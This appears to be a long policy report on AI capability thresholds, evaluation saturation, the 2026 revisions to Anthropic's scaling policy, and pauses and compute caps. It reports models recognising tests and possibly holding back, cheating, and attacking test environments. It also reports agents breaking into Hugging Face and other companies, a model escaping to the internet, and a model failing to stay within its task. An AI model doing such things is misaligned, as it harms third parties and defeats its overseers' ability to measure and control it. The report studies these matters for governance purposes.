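Anthropic distinguishes between tests that can rule out a dangerous ability and tests that can rule it in. A rule-out test is relatively easy, so a model that fails it almost certainly lacks the ability, but a model that passes may still lack it. A rule-in test is much harder, and a model that passes it probably has the ability. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

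As models improve, they pass all the rule-out tests. Researchers say that such a test is saturated, and it then no longer helps a developer to show that a threshold has not been reached. Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests:

- In biology, it passed the rule-out mark on all six of a set of computing tasks related to pathogens, the first Anthropic model to do so.
- On questions about unusual biological engineering, it scored 60%, whereas biology PhDs had scored 14% on a sample of the questions.
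- In computer security, it solved nearly every task in a test called Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each.

Anthropic had no formal threshold for computer security, so that result triggered nothing. For biology, it relied on slower tests with people. Besides the virus protocol trial, it gave 20 biologists with PhDs up to 20 hours to design novel biological workflows. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the group with only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance that some participants would also have to fully succeed, but its graders didn't broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to work. More than a dozen specialists also questioned the model and found it useful for summarising research and producing ideas, but poor at telling good ideas from bad ones.

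These trials are closer to real misuse than a multiple-choice exam, but they are small, and they take so long that Anthropic had to run them on an earlier version of the model. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the CBRN-4 threshold but said the conclusion was less clear than it would like.

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic had even less to rely on when assessing a model's ability to do AI research. A model reaches the company's AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the cut-offs on short research tasks, so the company asked 16 of its staff whether the model could do the whole job. It reported that none of them believed it could.

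METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several weaknesses in this survey. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would therefore have given Anthropic the same reassuring result as sixteen who thought it was practically impossible.

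Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and said they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel pressure to give safer answers in conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard. One of the five never directly answered the original question. The survey's introduction also described it to staff as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the threshold applied, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

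Staff may find such questions hard to answer. In a passage of the system card quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*, estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR was sceptical for a similar reason, as its own experiments with software developers had shown that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their work.

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, but it considered the published evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a scientific field. The second kind of evidence is good, but it arrives only after release, so it can't be used for a trigger that has to work before release.

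Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model passes every test for an ability, the developer should presume the model has the ability or admit that it needed better tests. Anthropic could reply that it never meant a pass on its rule-out tests to prove anything. That is fair for each test on its own, but if a developer has few tests that could show a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold depends on what the developer's managers decide.

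Later in 2026, Anthropic relied on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Such comparisons save work and are reasonable if the earlier assessment was right, but they repeat any mistake in it. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepts the comparison but complains that the tests of autonomous research remain fully saturated and that he sees no sign of a fix.

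A high score on a saturated test can also be disputed. In September 2026, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic qualified the result because the test appeared saturated and relied on simulation. Both are equally good reasons to be cautious about a high score or a low one.

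### Why a developer may prefer a low score

A developer wants a high score on a public leaderboard because it attracts customers, but is better off with a low score on a test that could trigger expensive duties. These incentives affect how hard the developer looks for mistakes.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so low on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's engineers looked for the problem because the low score puzzled them and made the model look weak. If a test of dangerous biology had understated the model's ability by the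 same factor, the company would have had less reason to look, and a regulator might have seen only the lower number.

Weak elicitation can happen without dishonesty. A team with a deadline may stop improving its harness once its model scores well below the threshold, while a team whose model is slightly above it has a reason to check every question for errors. If both teams correct only the errors that raise their scores, the published scores will be too low on average, even though each correction was legitimate.

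A developer can also test a model too early, before the last stage of training or before other people have built better tools for it. Anthropic's policy takes account of tools that might exist soon, but the company's staff had to imagine these tools when they answered the survey. METR especially doubted that people could judge the limits of a model they had used only briefly.

A developer may also be able to choose among tests. In figures from OpenAI that the programmer Simon Willison collected, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a security test called ExploitBench and 42.4% on another called ExploitGym. Both scores are valid because ExploitGym is harder. A rule triggered by a score of 70% would apply to the model if the rule used ExploitBench, but not if it used ExploitGym. A company allowed to pick its own test would have a motive to pick the harder one for the safety rule and advertise its result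 on the easier one.

Even when tests are equally difficult, a company can choose which result to report. Suppose five tests measure the same ability, each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 5 points, and the model's true score is 82. On average, the lowest of the five results will be about 76 and the highest about 88. With those results, the company would exceed a trigger at 80 if it reported the highest but could stay below it by reporting the lowest.

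For its automated biology tests, Anthropic tries several versions of a model, including some without safety training so that refusals don't hide what the model knows, and reports the highest score. This is good evidence that the company is not simply trying to look safe, but chance can still affect the result. On a test about acquiring an influenza virus, where 0.80 was the mark for ruling in a lower threshold, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, while two earlier Claude models had scored 0.845 and 0.89. An automatic trigger at 0.80 would have caught the two older models and missed the newer one, although Anthropic considered the newer one its strongest model in biology.

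Finally, a company can define the threshold narrowly. To reach Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold, a model must fully automate a researcher's job. METR objects that research might speed up enormously even if people still chose its direction and AI carried out all the experiments and programming. Anthropic has another threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, but had only preliminary ways to measure it. A narrow definition makes false alarms rarer and misses more common, so it suits a developer that has to bear the consequences of every alarm.

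These examples show how much room a company would have to lower a score deliberately, and how hard it would be for an outsider to tell a deliberate choice from an ordinary one. None of them proves that a company has done this. Outside testers also have limited independence. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models that recognise a test

Like Volkswagen's software, an AI model can sometimes recognise a test, but no engineer has to program it to do so. Test tasks often look artificial, and models learn about AI testing from the text they train on.

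Developers commonly measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions, in its answer or its reasoning, that it may be facing a test. Opus 4.6 did better on this measure than Opus 4.5. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use without mentioning it. The count can therefore fall while models become better at recognising tests, and Mowshowitz expects this to happen with future versions. METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

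Recognising a test doesn't mean that a model will underperform. It might try as hard as ever, or behave better than usual, which would affect tests of conduct more than tests of ability. But if a capable model could recognise a test and hold back, a low score would be weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability scores low 10% of the time by accident, and a model without it scores low 95% of the time. After a low score, the probability that the model has the ability falls to

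(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

Now suppose that a model with the ability would hold back on half of the tests it would otherwise pass. It then scores low 55% of the time, and a low score leaves a probability of about 13% that the model has the ability. The figures are invented, but in general, holding back makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. A high score remains nearly as strong as evidence that a model has it, because a model can't easily demonstrate an ability it lacks unless it cheats or has seen the answers.

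METR found the cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, since OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders can't determine whether this has happened with tests before release and would need deep access to the company's systems.

A model may help to run its own tests. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results, partly because staff were short of time. The company thinks this posed no significant risk because it found no sign that the model had dangerous aims of its own, but that finding also came from tests of the model.

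### Whether capability tests are still better than compute

Despite these problems, Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than training compute, because the danger largely comes from what a model can do. Tests can also measure different abilities separately, which a training compute figure cannot do. For example, Anthropic's trials suggested that Opus 4.6 was much better at summarising biological research than at helping experts write a protocol without critical failures.

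People can also find and correct errors in a test. METR could calculate three time horizons because it had records of what the model did, and OpenAI's engineers could identify individual bad questions. Recalculating a model's training compute gives a more exact total but doesn't account for better algorithms.

However, a developer can't lower its compute figure by measuring with less effort. Replacing a compute threshold with a capability test would catch more of the efficiently trained models, but it would miss models if testers failed to bring out their abilities or the models didn't show them.

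A high score is much stronger evidence than a low one. A regulator has strong grounds to demand safeguards if experts using a model produce protocols with almost no critical failures. If the protocols are poor, the regulator still has to ask how much time the experts had, which version of the model they used and how much effort went into the test.

A rule could address this by requiring the developer to prove that its model is below a threshold, so that weak tests would count against the company. But once models score near the top of the tests used to rule out a capability, a harmless model may be unable to pass. Under such a rule, Anthropic would probably have had to treat Opus 4.6 as having reached AI R&D-4 in February 2026. METR's later assessment suggests that this would have been a false alarm. A company could accept that error fairly easily if it only had to write an extra safety report,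 which Anthropic chose to do. If crossing the threshold had required a halt, the same error would have stopped work on a model that METR considered very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

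## Committing in advance to pause at a capability threshold

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic's policy did include a promise to halt: if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, the company would stop training more powerful ones. This is an if-then commitment, which has the form:

If a model has dangerous ability X and safeguards Y are not ready, training or release stops until they are.

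A company has to pause only if its model crosses the capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons to its most capable models, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with motivating staff to build these protections.

### The wording of the promises

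Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. It required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above, which cover the most dangerous models, largely undefined because it didn't yet know what they would require.

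In October 2024, Anthropic made the conditions that trigger stronger safeguards more flexible. It no longer had to use tests chosen in advance, but it had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict. The threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help became a "checkpoint", which led to more testing but no longer automatically required stronger safeguards.

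In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. Each company sets its own thresholds, and no government can enforce the promises.

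OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. For each type of danger, it now defines a High level of ability, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which also requires them during development. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026):

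- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

The framework uses no compute threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, deals with the legal ones.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but the policy calls these goals "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models and explains why it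 thinks the benefits justify those risks.

Anthropic found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected, partly because its models already scored near the maximum on its quick biology tests. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This ambiguity made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, because in doubtful cases the company had applied the stricter safeguards.

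The difficulty of acting alone explains more of why Anthropic changed its promise. Anthropic thought one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. It cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Under the old promise, Anthropic could have faced a pause with no foreseeable end. It rejected the option of defining the higher levels to make compliance easy, because this would have been contrary to the spirit of the policy.

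Anthropic also pointed to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

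Whether that is true depends on how rivals respond. Suppose four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

If one of the four companies stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 14.3%. The pause would do harm only if it raised each remaining company's risk from 5% to more than about 6.6%. The numbers are invented, but they show that with four companies, Anthropic's argument holds only if a pause makes each rival at least about a third more dangerous. Anthropic gives no estimate of this effect and acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

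Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some dismissed all such promises by AI companies as worthless. In Millennium Post's *AI Beyond Regulatory Reach?*, two legal researchers blame the market more than Anthropic, since a firm that slows down alone risks losing ground to competitors.

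Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus asked his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to pause has the same purpose, because a company has the most to lose by stopping when it has a powerful new model and close competitors. To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly and explained why, but it did so as its models were approaching the higher thresholds, when the old promise would have started to matter.

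### Clauses that can weaken a commitment

A company can avoid a pause by deciding that its model lacks the capability that would trigger one or that its safeguards are good enough, so it matters who decides. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment and any plans to continue. The officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, have to approve the risk report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

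Outside experts have less power. Anthropic must obtain an external review only when its report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish criticism, but they can't stop the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal safety group may review decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. In November the company also began giving four outside organisations, including METR, access to assess its models and safeguards from inside, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

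Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls for the lower safety levels. Anthropic found this too rigid for future models, so version 3.0 instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that they have contained the risk. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a company has installed a listed control, but experts can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and would like independent bodies to judge such arguments.

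The new policy still includes some promises to delay development, but they depend on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic currently defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

| Anthropic's position | Competitors' safeguards | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | Any | Delay until it can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead |
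| No clear lead | All strong | Delay until its own safeguards are as good |
| No clear lead | At least one weak | No promise to delay |

One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead. If it has four close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is 41%. Anthropic also needs "strong evidence" about these safeguards, which its competitors may keep secret. OpenAI's framework has a milder exception. If a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

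Both companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. Anthropic lists three more versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when technology changes quickly, but competitors and the public then can't rely on a promise about a future model. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August as its models approached the highest threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

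### Pauses and delays in 2026

The table lists the main halts and delays that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from July through November, sorted by cause. The causes are a threshold set in advance, an incident in which a model did something its developer had not authorised, and a failed test of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends).

| Date | Company | What stopped | How long | Cause |
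|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied by task | Incident |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Incident |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Until each task met them | Threshold |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Several weeks | Incident and threshold |
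| August–September | OpenAI | Astra's release, then general access to its advanced hacking abilities | Several weeks for the release; no end date for the limits | Threshold |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on 18 November | Failed alignment test |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Early training of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for the training | None of the three |

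The first halts came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped the riskiest research runs, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring.

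OpenAI has given different accounts of what caused these measures. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the attack forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its own post the same day cited both the attack and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. The attack better explains the first halts, because OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until the night of 6 August.

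### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules, while other work continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Eleven days later, many Astra tasks were still on hold, and the company was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

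OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Testers had found that Astra could take control of a computer through a well-defended web browser when the browser opened a single file. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

In the same post, OpenAI said its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra soon afterwards but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

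OpenAI acted on 7 August, before it could confirm the ability, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. But it judged both the model's ability and its own safeguards, and it wrote much of the safeguard standard during the same few weeks. It confirmed the ability and declared itself ready on the same day, so it never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. An outside judge might have confirmed the ability earlier or approved the safeguards later.

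### Later incidents and a failed alignment test

On 20 September, a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research task from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes future halts easier to carry out, no matter who orders them.

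Eight days later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests* reports that Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems work, said the model had not met the requirements for staying within its task, getting permission for its actions and communicating with the user. According to etnet's *OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026), she said the model had regressed in two respects. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model so far on 1 September, so a newer model had done worse within a month. A capability threshold would not have detected this, because the problem was how the model used its abilities.

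Anthropic's delay fits none of the three causes. On 30 November, its chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed the early training of its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve its security and alignment and, in Amodei's words, "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had moved the training from November to January and had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

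The delay is some evidence that a company can slow down without a binding commitment, because it came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, when investors might have preferred speed. But the delay is easy to reverse. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is also an if-then commitment, but its condition depends on what the company's leaders believe.

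Under one of the measures, which doesn't depend on capability tests, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. A developer can't avoid a fixed wait by getting a low score, but two weeks is unlikely to be long enough to fix a serious problem. For legislation, Amodei proposes a minimum wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones, which would again require someone to measure capability. He also wants the law to block training or release when a model passes certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set those thresholds, and he doesn't suggest values for them.

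### How much the thresholds contributed

Incidents alone explain three of the eight entries in the table, and a preset threshold alone explains two, both about Astra. This supports the view that thresholds mostly failed to constrain developers. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it had to pause, and OpenAI continued some work on a model it thought might be Critical. The models that attacked Hugging Face had not reached the Critical level, since Astra was the first to do so and played no part in the attack. The models that caused OpenAI's most serious known incident therefore did not trigger its main threshold for halting development.

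OpenAI attributes that attack to weak protection during testing, and believes the safeguards it used for public products would have prevented it. Its monitoring had not covered all the training and test runs in which models used tools. A lower Critical threshold might have covered the models involved, but so would a simpler rule requiring monitoring whenever a capable model could use tools.

The more favourable view is that thresholds prepared companies to act. OpenAI already had a definition of Critical and a plan for models that approached it, and it announced restrictions on Astra the day after its judgement. Without the framework, managers would have had to argue about what counted as too dangerous with a valuable model at stake. Anthropic's experience in 2025 also suggests that a threshold can work without causing a pause, because the prospect of a pause led the company to build safeguards.

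This explanation is convincing for the August restrictions on Astra but much weaker for the halts that followed incidents. A company whose agents had just broken into another company would have strong legal and commercial reasons to stop, with or without a framework. A framework doesn't guarantee a prompt response either. Google DeepMind adopted one broadly similar to Anthropic's, but when Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, Google didn't disclose it until September, after a newspaper's inquiry, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

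The evidence covers a few months at two companies and is mostly self-reported, so it doesn't show how either would have behaved without thresholds. It does show that a pause tied only to capability leaves out two common reasons for stopping, serious incidents and failed alignment tests. A designer could also require a halt in those cases and set the conditions for resuming in advance. No company has yet faced the hardest case, in which it has confirmed a Critical ability, admits that its safeguards are inadequate, and has a competitor close behind.

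## Pausing or slowing AI by capping compute

If a government capped the compute every company could use for training or research, a careful developer could slow down without losing ground to careless rivals. Proposals for slowing AI differ widely in what they would limit, and some of the best known don't specify a quantity.

### What each proposal limits

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed a letter calling on AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The phrase doesn't specify how to measure power. The pause would have covered DeepSeek's V3 if power meant test scores, since V3 scored higher than GPT-4, but not if it meant training compute, since V3 used less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated total. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's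 compute, so other companies could only guess where a compute limit lay.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, later drafted an international agreement that would regulate training runs by the number of operations they use. It would permit small runs, monitor larger ones and ban the largest. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while leaving today's safe applications available. An unmonitored building could hold at most the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

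AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI development, concentrates on how American companies divide their compute. It offers four options:

- A temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers.
- Minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
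- An age limit, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate.

Companies would have to publish the code and results of the required safety research, with a few exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would therefore pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. AI Futures Project calls the first three options "imperfect proxies" for risk. It thinks the risk ceiling is the best of the four if assessors are competent, but also the hardest to set up.

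*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities research. Companies would publish audited accounts of how they use all their chips. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research before the cap. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI) by a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent AI from taking control from people, and want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable.

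In a smaller proposal from the same month, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the forum contributor ptd (2026) asks companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks. The 25% figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs.

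ptd derives the 205 by comparing the damage from Chernobyl, which it puts at $700 billion, with the $3–6 billion in damage from the worst AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, AI attacks would reach the scale of Chernobyl at a score between about 203 and 208. ptd admits this is heavily simplified. The doubling rate comes from an older relationship between the index and METR's time horizon, which does not measure damage. The proposal would also leave three-quarters of a company's compute unrestricted at a score only 5 points below the level at which the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform top human experts. ptd defends the proposal as something companies might accept and as a precedent for stricter rules.

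In a July 2026 letter, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). The think tank IFP counted more than 1,300 signatories. The letter did not specify a limit.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, but none of his plan's three steps includes a compute figure. He prefers checkpoints based on capability, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

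### The arithmetic of a cap

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows fifteenfold a year. If a cap freezes training runs at their present size, effective compute still grows threefold a year.

Three is a fifth of fifteen, but progress would not fall to a fifth of its former pace. Each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, so the two rates have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

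log 3 / log 15 ≈ 0.41

Progress continues at about 41% of its former pace, so an advance that used to take a year takes nearly two and a half years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, progress continues at log 6 / log 30, or about 53%, of its former pace.

| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of former pace | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 3x, no cap | 15x | 100% | 2.6 years |
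| Efficiency grows 3x, training runs frozen | 3x | 41% | 6.3 years |
| Efficiency grows 6x, no cap | 30x | 100% | 2.0 years |
| Efficiency grows 6x, training runs frozen | 6x | 53% | 3.9 years |

A cap on the size of training runs therefore slows progress without stopping it, and has the least effect when methods are improving fastest. To hold effective compute constant, a government would have to lower the cap to a third of its previous value every year, or to a sixth in the faster case.

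A freeze also delays progress less if compute would have grown slowly anyway. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts slower growth because investors facing uncertain returns will expand in smaller steps and larger projects take longer to complete. If compute would only have doubled each year, effective compute would have grown sixfold a year, and a freeze would slow progress to 61% of that pace.

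A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research delays developers once, while a freeze on the amount would delay them more with every year it lasted. In Larsen and Dean's example, a 15% cap cuts that share from 64%, a 4.3-fold reduction. But if the company's total compute grows fivefold a year, its capabilities compute is back to its old size after about 11 months and then grows as fast as before. Those 11 months are close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay, although the match may be partly luck because the 64% is only an example.

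From the same starting point, the 5% share in the August plan would set the capabilities budget back by about 19 months. AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which reduces the setback to about 14 months. It also acknowledges a flaw in its proposal: a fixed share gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak, but extra time would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI could help with safety research. The nine-month age limit, by contrast, hardly slows companies while their models contribute little to research, and slows them more as the models improve.

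### Whether efficiency would keep improving

The calculation for a freeze assumes that efficiency keeps growing threefold a year. But researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also need compute. If a cap covers only the largest training runs, a company can move its spare chips to experiments, and efficiency may improve faster than before. *Keep The Future Human*, which supports caps, expects them to make companies put their resources into better and more specialised small systems. It presents this as good news for start-ups, but the same work would weaken the cap. A cap on all research compute should also slow efficiency gains.

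Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. Both compute and METR's time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms, and the two steady trends then imply that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve that of the time horizon, and a lasting freeze on compute would eventually stop progress.

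This would make a broad cap much more powerful than the 41% suggests, but the evidence for it is limited. Many other things grew during those years, including the number of AI researchers, so two parallel trends can't show that compute was the cause. Whitfill and colleagues add experiments that are consistent with their theory, but they call this evidence limited. Their model also rules out by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving algorithms at an accelerating rate without more hardware. That is one of the outcomes that supporters of caps most want to prevent, so the model's results can't reassure them about it.

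A simple model gives an idea of how quickly efficiency gains might fade. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and K the compute available for experiments, in suitable units, and suppose that

growth rate of A = K / A^β

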